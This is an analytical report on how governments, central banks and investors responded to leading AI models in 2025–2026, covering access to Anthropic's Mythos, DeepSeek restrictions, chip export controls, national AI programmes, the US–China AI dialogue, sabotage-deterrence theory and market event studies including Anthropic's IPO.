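About a week after the Mythos announcement, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the April 2026 spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Most had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated the talks, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*.

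Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called Anthropic's model "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company but said the model could be "really bad" in the wrong hands and that there was no governance framework to deal with it. Bailey thought rules written too early might miss their target or distort the technology, while rules written too late might come after things were out of control.

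Few of these officials could check what the model did. Anthropic had given it to roughly 50 organisations, most of them American. A European bank executive said the threat was serious if Anthropic's account was true, but that it was too early to know. The new head of the European Banking Authority said his agency was still considering its response.

Officials outside the United States feared that American officials knew more about Mythos than they did, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, wanted to raise Mythos with other ministers because they had "a common interest" in a resilient financial system. Several Europeans urged American officials to share what they knew. Finance chiefs from the G7 group of rich democracies discussed an international framework for governing AI, but it was unclear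 what would follow.

They had reason to complain, since American officials had already called in the heads of large banks and discussed the model with Anthropic. But the British government was well informed. Its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, assessed Mythos in April and found that it could carry out attacks that would take human professionals days.

Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, objected to the advantage that Mythos could give banks with access to it. On 21 April he said that all relevant institutions should have the technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). A bank with Mythos could find its weaknesses before its competitors found theirs. In early May, EU finance ministers also pressed for European companies to get access, according to Reporter.gr's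 *ΕΕ*, a Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Most of the others spoke about cyberattacks, and none of the reported remarks mentioned Anthropic's rank among developers.

### Who got access, and on what terms

| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April | Roughly 50 partners get Mythos Preview, and Britain's institute tests it | Partners use it to find and fix flaws |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Each must first meet its security requirements |
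| 12 June | All foreign nationals lose Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | US export order |
| 26 June | Some American organisations regain Mythos 5 | US government approval |
| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gets Mythos 5 | No access to the newer Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 | Verified organisations only, in tiers that set the permitted uses |

Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said on 16 April that British financial institutions would have Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Five days later, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported that European banks might wait days or weeks while Anthropic carried out security checks.

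The June expansion went much further. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had chosen organisations for which an attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name the countries. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* listed Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and several European states, and reported that the new users included Samsung, the payments network Swift and NATO. China was not on the list, and Anthropic does not offer Claude there.

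A private company was therefore deciding which countries' infrastructure to help first, after consulting its own government. Ten days later the US government overruled it with an export order. The order made no exception for allies that share intelligence with Washington, such as Britain and Canada, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that some early users, including the American security companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost its access.

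It is unclear how much access ENISA had before the order. The Financial Times had reported at the start of June that the agency was among the new users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) instead described an offer in late May, followed by months of argument over what the agency could use. Most likely Anthropic had agreed in principle to give ENISA access, and the order came before they settled the details.

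Foreign users also waited for Mythos 5 after the export controls ended. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but according to *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic was still working with the government on giving Mythos 5 to international partners. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, which it withheld from ENISA and, according to Bloomberg's source, from the British institute.

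Trahan, one of the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, said in November that Washington had been wrong to keep Mythos from its Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. By that month, access had spread well beyond operators of critical infrastructure. India's software industry association, Nasscom, had reportedly written to Anthropic arguing that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. On 21 November Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, said it had access to Mythos 5.2 but did not say which tier, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

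OpenAI supplied some of what Anthropic and Washington held back. It gave its security models to NATO, ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The company says ENISA used them to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and that Poland's agency found six in a widely used router system. OpenAI was promoting its product, but the developers of the affected software have published fixes, so outsiders can check the claims. Anthropic had predicted in June that many competitors would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. The Financial Times wrote the same day that GPT-5.5 already had similar abilities. A government that waits a few months can often get a comparable model from another developer.

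### Restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later its chatbot was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and chip-company shares fell sharply. Governments had already begun to restrict the chatbot.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | US Navy | Told personnel not to use DeepSeek for work or privately | Security and ethical concerns about its origin and use |
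| 29 January | India's finance ministry | Told staff to avoid DeepSeek and ChatGPT on office devices | Confidentiality of government documents |
| 30 January | Italy's data protection authority | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Inadequate answers about what it collected and where it stored it |
| 31 January | NASA | Banned it from agency devices and networks | Servers outside the United States |
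| 31 January | Texas | Banned it from state devices | Harvesting of data by Chinese apps |
| 31 January | Taiwan's digital ministry | Barred government agencies and critical infrastructure from using it | Leaks and transfer of data abroad |
| 4 February | Australia's home affairs department | Ordered it off federal government devices | An unacceptable security risk |
| Early February | South Korea's defence, trade and other ministries | Blocked it on official computers | Possible leaks of sensitive information |
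| 15 February | South Korea's privacy regulator | Suspended new downloads until late April | Failure to follow Korean privacy law |
| March | Bureaus of the US Commerce Department | Banned it from government devices | Protection of department information |
| 27 June | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Unlawful transfer of users' data to China |
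| 9 July | Czech government | Banned it in public administration | The Chinese state could demand the data |

Almost all the reasons that the agencies in the table gave for acting concern data. DeepSeek's app sent users' conversations to servers in China, where the law can oblige companies to help the state. None of the agencies said it acted because R1 had nearly caught up with American models.

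Few of the orders against DeepSeek covered the weights of its R1 model, which anyone could download and run without sending data to China. Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own clouds within about ten days of its release. Australia, Taiwan and Texas had also banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from official devices before 2024, and the Texas order against DeepSeek named other Chinese apps too. Italy's regulator was harder to accuse of singling out a Chinese company because it had blocked ChatGPT in 2023.

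R1's success still affected the timing. Alibaba had released capable open-weight models throughout 2024 without prompting a similar response, and regulators rarely put effort into an app that few people use. DeepSeek's sudden popularity brought it to officials' attention, and they applied rules they already used for foreign apps.

### Did the chip controls fail?

R1 also started an argument about American policy, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model R1 is built on, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about $5.6m. That figure covers 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour for the final run, and leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the chips themselves.

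Critics of the export controls argued that DeepSeek had matched American models despite them, and that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. But DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 rules and not banned until October 2023. V3 is therefore better evidence of a loophole in the first controls than of a failure of the tighter ones that replaced them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on high-end chips, not money.

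Amodei took this side in an essay that January. He argued that training costs were falling for everyone, so DeepSeek's results were roughly what one would expect from a developer several months behind. He thought the next generation of models would need so many chips that controls would matter more. Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors lack chips, and Nvidia benefits from selling to them, so neither company was neutral. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. If so, restricting chips would not be enough to stop a follower from learning from the leader.

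Washington has since both loosened and tightened its export controls. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, the chip that replaced the H800, but it dropped the requirement three months later. That December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies using advanced chips in other countries' data centres, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Exports of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The Biden administration had already published a worldwide licensing system with a similar aim a week before R1 came out, but Trump had scrapped it.

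### Domestic models and computing

The June order against Anthropic alarmed European officials more than any benchmark result had. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

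Researchers disagreed about how Europe should secure access to capable AI models. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build its own, because American ones could be shut off at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a model that could compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He recommended securing access by contract, in exchange for data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Mistral had fallen far behind, and that Europe lacked large data centres and the electricity to run them.

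Most of the large public programmes began before either R1 or Mythos.

| Place | Programme and date | Sum or scale | Did it follow a lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | InvestAI, February 2025 | Target of €200bn, including €20bn for very large computing centres | It came three weeks after R1, but expanded a computing scheme from 2024 |
| France | Pledges at the Paris AI summit, February 2025 | €109bn, mostly from private and foreign investors | No, France had planned the summit well before R1 |
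| Britain | National AI plan, January 2025, and a sovereign AI unit that June | Up to £500m for the unit | The plan came a week before R1 |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models from 2023, and the Stargate UAE data centre, May 2025 | 1 gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt site | Partly after ChatGPT, though a state institute had built a language model in 2022 |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state-owned AI company, May 2025 | First order of 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips | No single lead, since AI was already part of the kingdom's economic plan |
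| India | IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 | About $1.25bn over five years | After ChatGPT, with a domestic model added ten days after R1 |
| Japan | Support for chips and AI, November 2024 | More than ¥10tn (about $65bn) by 2030 | Before R1 |

The sums are not comparable, because some are public spending and others combine public money with private pledges. For example, companies and investors had pledged €150bn of the €200bn in InvestAI.

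India offers the clearest case of a government reacting to a particular model, DeepSeek's R1. On 30 January 2025 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country would have its own foundation model within about ten months, and praised DeepSeek's low costs. R1 encouraged countries with modest budgets because it suggested that a follower could get close to the frontier cheaply. The Indian government had already approved funding and was arranging access to chips, so R1 changed India's goal and urgency more than its spending.

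The plan for Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act predates the American order. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked for such a law in September 2024. The Commission published the proposal in June 2026, the same month as the order, and it aims to keep the EU's access to important AI from depending on foreign states, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026). The order gave the bill's supporters a better argument and may help it pass.

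The Gulf states have mostly chosen to share in the leaders' success. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are partners in Stargate UAE, and a state-backed Emirati fund has invested in OpenAI. This is closer to bandwagoning than to balancing, and resembles the bargain Röttger wants for Europe. The arrangement brings computing power into the country but leaves the best models and the export licences for the chips under American control. Australia may end up with a similar arrangement, since Anthropic is considering training data centres there.

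### China and the American leaders

China began responding to American leadership in AI years before ChatGPT, with a 2017 government plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. The government blocks ChatGPT and, since August 2023, has required chatbots offered to the Chinese public to be registered. On the American side, OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. Chinese developers have therefore faced little foreign competition at home, regardless of who led abroad.

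In January 2025 China set up a 60bn yuan (about $8bn) AI investment fund, a few days before DeepSeek's R1 appeared. After the United States allowed H20 sales again that summer, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips, citing security. Beijing did not want to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off. European officials voiced the same worry about Fable 5 a year later.

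### The US–China dialogue

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to regular talks on AI when they met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Beijing called these an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, but Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the two texts probably differ less than they seem to.

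Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He did not mention any limit on development.

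Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and said AI must stay under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but that claim is doubtful because the White House had published no account of its own by the next day. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

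The new American chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed chips among the unresolved disputes. The two governments are trying to reduce the risk of accidents while competing for the lead.

The dialogue is hard to tie to any one event. It followed the Hugging Face attack and the executives' calls for pacing, but Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May, before the attack, to communicate better about AI risks. American and Chinese officials had also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks produced little, though that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

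### Would a state sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected rival states to treat a country that got too far ahead much more harshly. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then led Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that everyone would suffer if it lost control of the system. In either case, its rivals could not safely wait and see.

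Those rivals would therefore threaten to stop the project, and could carry out the threat. Spies could tamper with a training run, and hackers could disable a data centre's power supply or cooling. If this failed, a state could bomb the site. The paper argues that large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, so each state would expect sabotage if it tried to gain a monopoly, and would not try. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that states make clear which actions would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

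Critics have focused on the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which works by threatening retaliation after an attack, and a missile launch is unmistakable. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, based on its own judgement that a rival's project was about to succeed. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, argued that states could not see each other's progress well enough to do this, or be sure that one attack would be enough. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model held elsewhere or the researchers' knowledge. Three analysts at the research organisation RAND added that attacks on data centres could start the war that the threat is supposed to prevent.

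The hardest problem is probably seeing how close a rival is to a monopoly. If progress accelerates as in Gan's full-speed scenario, a state that waited for clear evidence might act too late, so a nervous state might attack a project that was never close. Hendrycks replies that deterrence does not need perfect information, because even a fair chance of sabotage makes a bid for dominance unattractive. He also argues that the alternatives, an unrestrained race or a treaty without enforcement, are worse because they would leave every state exposed.

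No government is publicly known to have attacked or openly threatened another country's AI project to stop it taking the lead. Amazon reported in March 2026 that drones had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the Iran war, but nothing suggests that the attackers wanted to slow an AI developer. The damage supports the claim that data centres are vulnerable, but not the prediction that states would strike them to stop a rival taking the lead.

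American chip controls come closest to the paper's reasoning, since they try to stop a rival from catching up. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. But the United States was ahead when it adopted this policy, and MAIM predicts threats from countries that are behind. Mythos was a mild test of that prediction, because for two months one American company, Anthropic, decided who could use it. No government is known to have threatened Anthropic over it, and America's allies lobbied for access instead. However, Mythos was far from a bid for dominance, and China's leaders, who would have the most reason to make such a threat, have not publicly said anything like one.

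## How do investors respond?

Share prices can move within minutes when a new leader emerges, while governments take months to respond. Markets should therefore give a good record of what people think a lead is worth, but the record has a large gap because OpenAI has never listed its shares and Anthropic did so only in November 2026. Most of the evidence concerns the companies around them, such as chipmakers, cloud providers, software companies and large shareholders.

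### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moved beyond what the general market move would predict. The researcher picks the day on which investors learned the news, then uses several months of earlier trading to fit a line between the share's daily return and the market's:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average daily drift, usually close to zero, and β is its sensitivity to the market. A share with a β of 2 tends to move 2% when the market moves 1%. The part of the move that the line does not predict is the abnormal return:

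abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Adding up several days of abnormal returns catches slow reactions, but it also lets in more unrelated news.

If a share's return typically differs from its expected return by 2.5 percentage points a day, an abnormal one-day fall of 2% after a model release is very weak evidence that the release caused it. Averaging over 47 unrelated releases reduces the typical error to about 0.4 points, but it does not correct for other news that tends to arrive at the same time as the releases.

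### Nvidia after DeepSeek R1

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. The figures come from Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank: Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares that day with a later Chinese release. Suppose that α is zero and Nvidia's β is 2, a plausible round number for a volatile chip company:

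expected return = 2 × −1.5% = −3.0%

abnormal return = −17.0% − (−3.0%) = −14.0%

Nvidia lost about $589bn in value, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the largest one-day loss in stock-market history. An estimated $485bn or so of it was specific to Nvidia rather than part of the wider market's fall. This estimate depends only slightly on the assumed β, Nvidia's sensitivity to market movements. The abnormal return, which excludes the effect of the market, is −14.75% with a β of 1.5 and −13.25% with a β of 2.5.

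A bigger problem is that the index includes Nvidia, so the simple calculation counts part of Nvidia's own fall as a market move. Nvidia made up roughly 6.5% of the S&P 500, so its fall accounts for about 1.1 percentage points of the index's 1.5% drop. The other companies together lost about 0.4%. Measured against them, Nvidia's expected return was −0.8% and its abnormal return −16.2%.

A move that large was not ordinary fluctuation, but its cause is less certain. Companies were reporting earnings that week, and R1 had already been available for seven days. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the event to 27 January because mainstream attention peaked then. An event study centred on the release date would have found little, because Nvidia's shares were higher on 24 January than before the release. Choosing the date after seeing when prices moved makes a reaction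 easier to find, and Taboga admits that the boundaries of his windows are somewhat arbitrary.

Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day, recovering more than two-fifths of the loss. They fell again in April over American tariffs, and in June 2025 they passed their price from before the first fall.

Demand for chips is better evidence of whether investors had made a mistake than a recovery in share prices, because shares also rise on later news. Investors had feared that developers who could train models cheaply would buy fewer chips, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44bn in the three months to April 2025 to $82bn a year later, according to Taboga. Weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on the OpenRouter marketplace grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, although their share of traffic fell from 64% to 23%.

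### Studies of many releases

In the best-known early study, Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang used an AI model to score how well systems like ChatGPT could do the tasks in each occupation, then calculated how exposed each company's workforce was. After ChatGPT came out, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by about 5%, according to Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski's *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). Investors seem to have expected the most exposed companies to become more productive, especially if they owned useful data.

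Borri and colleagues measured companies' exposure to AI by how closely their share prices followed weekly growth in AI use, which they calculated from OpenRouter's records of 380tn tokens from January 2024 to April 2026. Across 29 releases by frontier developers, the shares that followed AI use most closely beat those that followed it least by 1.7% over the five days around a release. Adjusting for known patterns in share returns, such as the effects of company size and recent momentum, cut the difference to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. The response to 36 releases by other developers was smaller.

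The same group of shares also did better in weeks without a frontier release, by 0.34% a week, compared with 0.60% over the whole period. Much of the gain therefore built up gradually. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use and attracts many software developers, so its customers may not represent other AI users.

These studies cannot distinguish leading models from other models released by leading companies. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), a study of bond yields, comes closer. It builds on work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major model releases, by a total of 1.5 percentage points over 2023 and 2024. Björkegren extended their list to 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about as much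 around the median open-weight one.

Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how bond investors responded to a release according to the model's performance or its distance from the frontier at the time. But the data are limited. The study counts 15 trading days on either side of each release, so its 47 releases fill about 1,450 window days in a period of roughly 700 trading days, and an average day falls inside two windows. Björkegren handles this by assuming that the effects of overlapping releases add up. He considers his results for shares too noisy to support a confident conclusion.

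### Who gains and who loses

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Taboga compared the market's response with its response to R1.

| Share or index | 24–27 January 2025, after R1 | 15–17 July 2026, after Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese developer | Not listed | −17.1% |
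| Z.ai, listed as Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |

The table shows price changes without adjusting for the overall market. Chip shares were already falling in July, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again, but no general market move explains a loss of a third in two days.

R1 was unusually cheap, and investors sold shares in the companies that supply computing. Kimi K3 cost only about 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol to run through a standard set of tests, so it gave little evidence about the demand for chips. But it replaced Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as the top open-weight model, and Z.ai's shares fell most. This is the clearest case of investors punishing a developer for losing a lead. Being overtaken is much worse for a company with little else to sell. Alibaba also publishes open-weight models, but it earns its money from shopping and cloud services, and its shares barely moved.

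After Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, investors preferred companies tied to Google over those tied to OpenAI. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, hardly moved on the day of the release but gained about 13% over the six trading days to 25 November. Broadcom, which helps design the chips Google used to train the model, rose 11% in one day. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, then fell about 10% in Tokyo.

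Gemini 3's lead was only one reason share prices moved. Berkshire Hathaway had just disclosed a stake in Alphabet, and reports that Meta might buy Google's chips came out the same week. Oracle's shares also fell about 23% that month, partly because the company was borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI.

Investors could not buy Anthropic's shares, so its rise in early 2026 mainly affected the share prices of companies it threatened. In February, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) described Claude Code as "melting down software stocks". Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16% on 3 February, days after Anthropic added legal tools to Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. OpenAI was then ahead on Epoch's index and in revenue, so these investors were reacting to what a product might replace, not to which developer was ahead.

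*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the event-study method to some of these announcements. It reports that around 24 February, shares in companies that sell business services traded at about twice their normal volume, but so did shares in the control group, which the news should not have affected. Only some of the service companies' shares fell sharply. The heavy trading may have reflected general nervousness about AI as much as a judgement on particular companies.

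Cybersecurity shares fell twice on news about Anthropic. CrowdStrike lost about 8% on 20 February, when Anthropic released a tool that looks for flaws in code, and 6% or 7% on 27 March, after news of the Claude Mythos Preview model leaked. Mythos was far more capable than the tool, but the fall was no larger. Investors may already have allowed for some of the danger. They also had reason to hesitate, because more attacks could increase demand for security. Anthropic soon named CrowdStrike as a partner in the model's restricted release.

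### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic sold 980m shares at $83 each and began trading on 19 November 2026. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The closing price valued the company at about $1.27tn counting only the shares already issued, or about $1.75tn, which many reports rounded to $1.8tn, including employees' stock options and restricted shares. The larger figure is fairer to compare with OpenAI's valuation, because private valuations normally count all of these.

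The S&P 500 fell 2.02% that day, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*. Assuming a β of 1, Anthropic's abnormal return would be about 19%, but the method doesn't really work here. A new share has no trading history from which to estimate β, and first-day gains like this are common because banks set the price low enough to be sure of selling every share.

Anthropic's initial public offering raised a record $81.3bn, and companies including Nvidia, Google and the chipmaker AMD invested another $26bn, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Buyers ordered about six times as many shares as were available, despite the warnings in Anthropic's filing. One warning was that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported.

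The next two weeks showed how little a single price says about a company's lead.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | Heavy demand |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | Early buyers took profits while the market fell |
| 20 November | About $86 | Caution about AI shares |
| 24 November | $82.78 | A wider technology sell-off, and sales by the chief executive and president |
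| 1 December | $112 | Favourable analysts, and entry into a major share index |
| 3 December | About $120 | A continuing rally |

Anthropic's shares traded close to their $83 IPO price on the second day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*) and fell below it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*). CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* reported a 50% rebound from the lowest point, so the shares must have fallen to about $75. The share price moved by more than half in less than two weeks, although Anthropic published no new accounts and its best public model did not fall behind.

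Much of the movement had nothing to do with Anthropic. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in a scandal shortly before the listing and returned on 23 November, and investors worried that spending on data centres might not pay off. PitchBook, a research company that had valued the shares at $79, expects 2027 to be a weak year as early shareholders become free to sell.

### OpenAI looks for money

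In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122bn at a valuation of $852bn. In September it sought $30bn at $1.4tn or more, then lowered the target to $20bn at $1.25tn because too few investors were interested, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, citing the Financial Times.

The details suggest a smaller failure than the first reports did. *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار*, an account of the same reporting in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that OpenAI had closed a first part of about $11bn on 6 November. By December, it was struggling to raise the remaining $9bn or so of the $20bn it sought. Even the reduced valuation was 47% higher than the one in March.

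Some investors thought that Anthropic's listing had hurt OpenAI. The listing alone cannot explain OpenAI's $1.25tn valuation, because OpenAI accepted it thirteen days before Anthropic's shares began trading. But OpenAI knew the listing was coming, and it had hurried to secure commitments beforehand, according to sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

The companies' losses explain more. OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss, including pay in shares, was about $13.5bn, some 24 times Anthropic's. Revenue alone would not justify a much lower price for OpenAI. Its third-quarter sales were roughly $14bn under Anthropic's accounting method, so a valuation of $1.25tn is about 89 times quarterly revenue. Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5tn, about 88 times its quarterly revenue.

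OpenAI also gave investors forecasts that soon looked doubtful. One source told Reuters that in October the company projected its revenue run rate would rise from $50bn to $70bn by the end of the year. The run rate did not grow in October or November, which left it nearly 20% below an internal target, partly because customers had been slow to adopt GPT-6.2 (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026)). OpenAI can reach its 2026 revenue forecast of $35bn even if the run rate stays flat, but its 2027 forecast of $105bn would require sales to triple.

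SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 10% after the news, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*, about as much as they fell after Gemini 3. South Korea's main index lost 5.2% the same Friday, and NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* attributed part of the sell-off to fears that OpenAI would buy fewer chips. Investors treat bad news about OpenAI as bad news for its suppliers, regardless of which developer is ahead.

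OpenAI said it had more than $130bn at the end of September, enough to cover losses like the third quarter's for more than two years, though its spending on computing will grow. The Financial Times thought it "too soon to say OpenAI has missed its window" to lead the industry, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

### Does money widen the lead?

A leader that raises money more cheaply can buy more computing power and build better models, which should make it easier to raise money again. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that this cycle has begun. Anthropic can now sell shares to the public, while OpenAI is in what he calls a "down-round trap", since a listing would probably value it below its last private price. He expects Anthropic and Google to pull away, and notes that Anthropic receives 55% of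 what businesses spend on direct access to models. That figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a large Anthropic shareholder.

Pejic's argument relies partly on his claim that Anthropic's shares had not "shot through the roof", which he takes as a sign that the market could not bear a second, riskier listing. But the day before he published it, the shares were trading 45% above the offer price. If the gain lasts, it could help OpenAI too.

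The last time investors clearly preferred one AI developer, the gap between it and its rivals did not widen. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6bn at a valuation of $157bn, about eight times Anthropic's valuation that year. It also asked its investors not to fund five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI, according to *OpenAI е поискала от инвеститорите си да не финансират конкурентни компании*, Investor.bg's Bulgarian version of a Reuters report. The request was not legally binding, and two of the investors, SoftBank and Fidelity, already held stakes in xAI. Nvidia, Microsoft and the Emirati fund MGX took part in that round and later invested in Anthropic. Amazon now owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

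Investors with stakes in several developers don't need to guess which will win, and have little reason to withhold money from any of them. Those that also sell chips or computing gain from sales as well as from their stakes, because developers spend much of the money on their products. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900bn on computing, $70bn of it within a year, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO*. The $70bn is roughly what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Part of the money will go to Google, which makes a competing model, so investment in the leader can end up funding a competitor's research.

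Large computing commitments make it more dangerous for a developer to lose investors' confidence, especially if it has no profitable business to fund them. OpenAI has agreed to about $750bn of computing by the end of the decade, nearly six times the money it holds, and must keep persuading investors or lenders to pay for it. Google can pay for computing with the profits from its search business. Investors also change their minds quickly. Oracle's shares rose 36% in one day in September 2025 after it reported huge orders, largely from OpenAI, but had lost the whole gain by the end of November.

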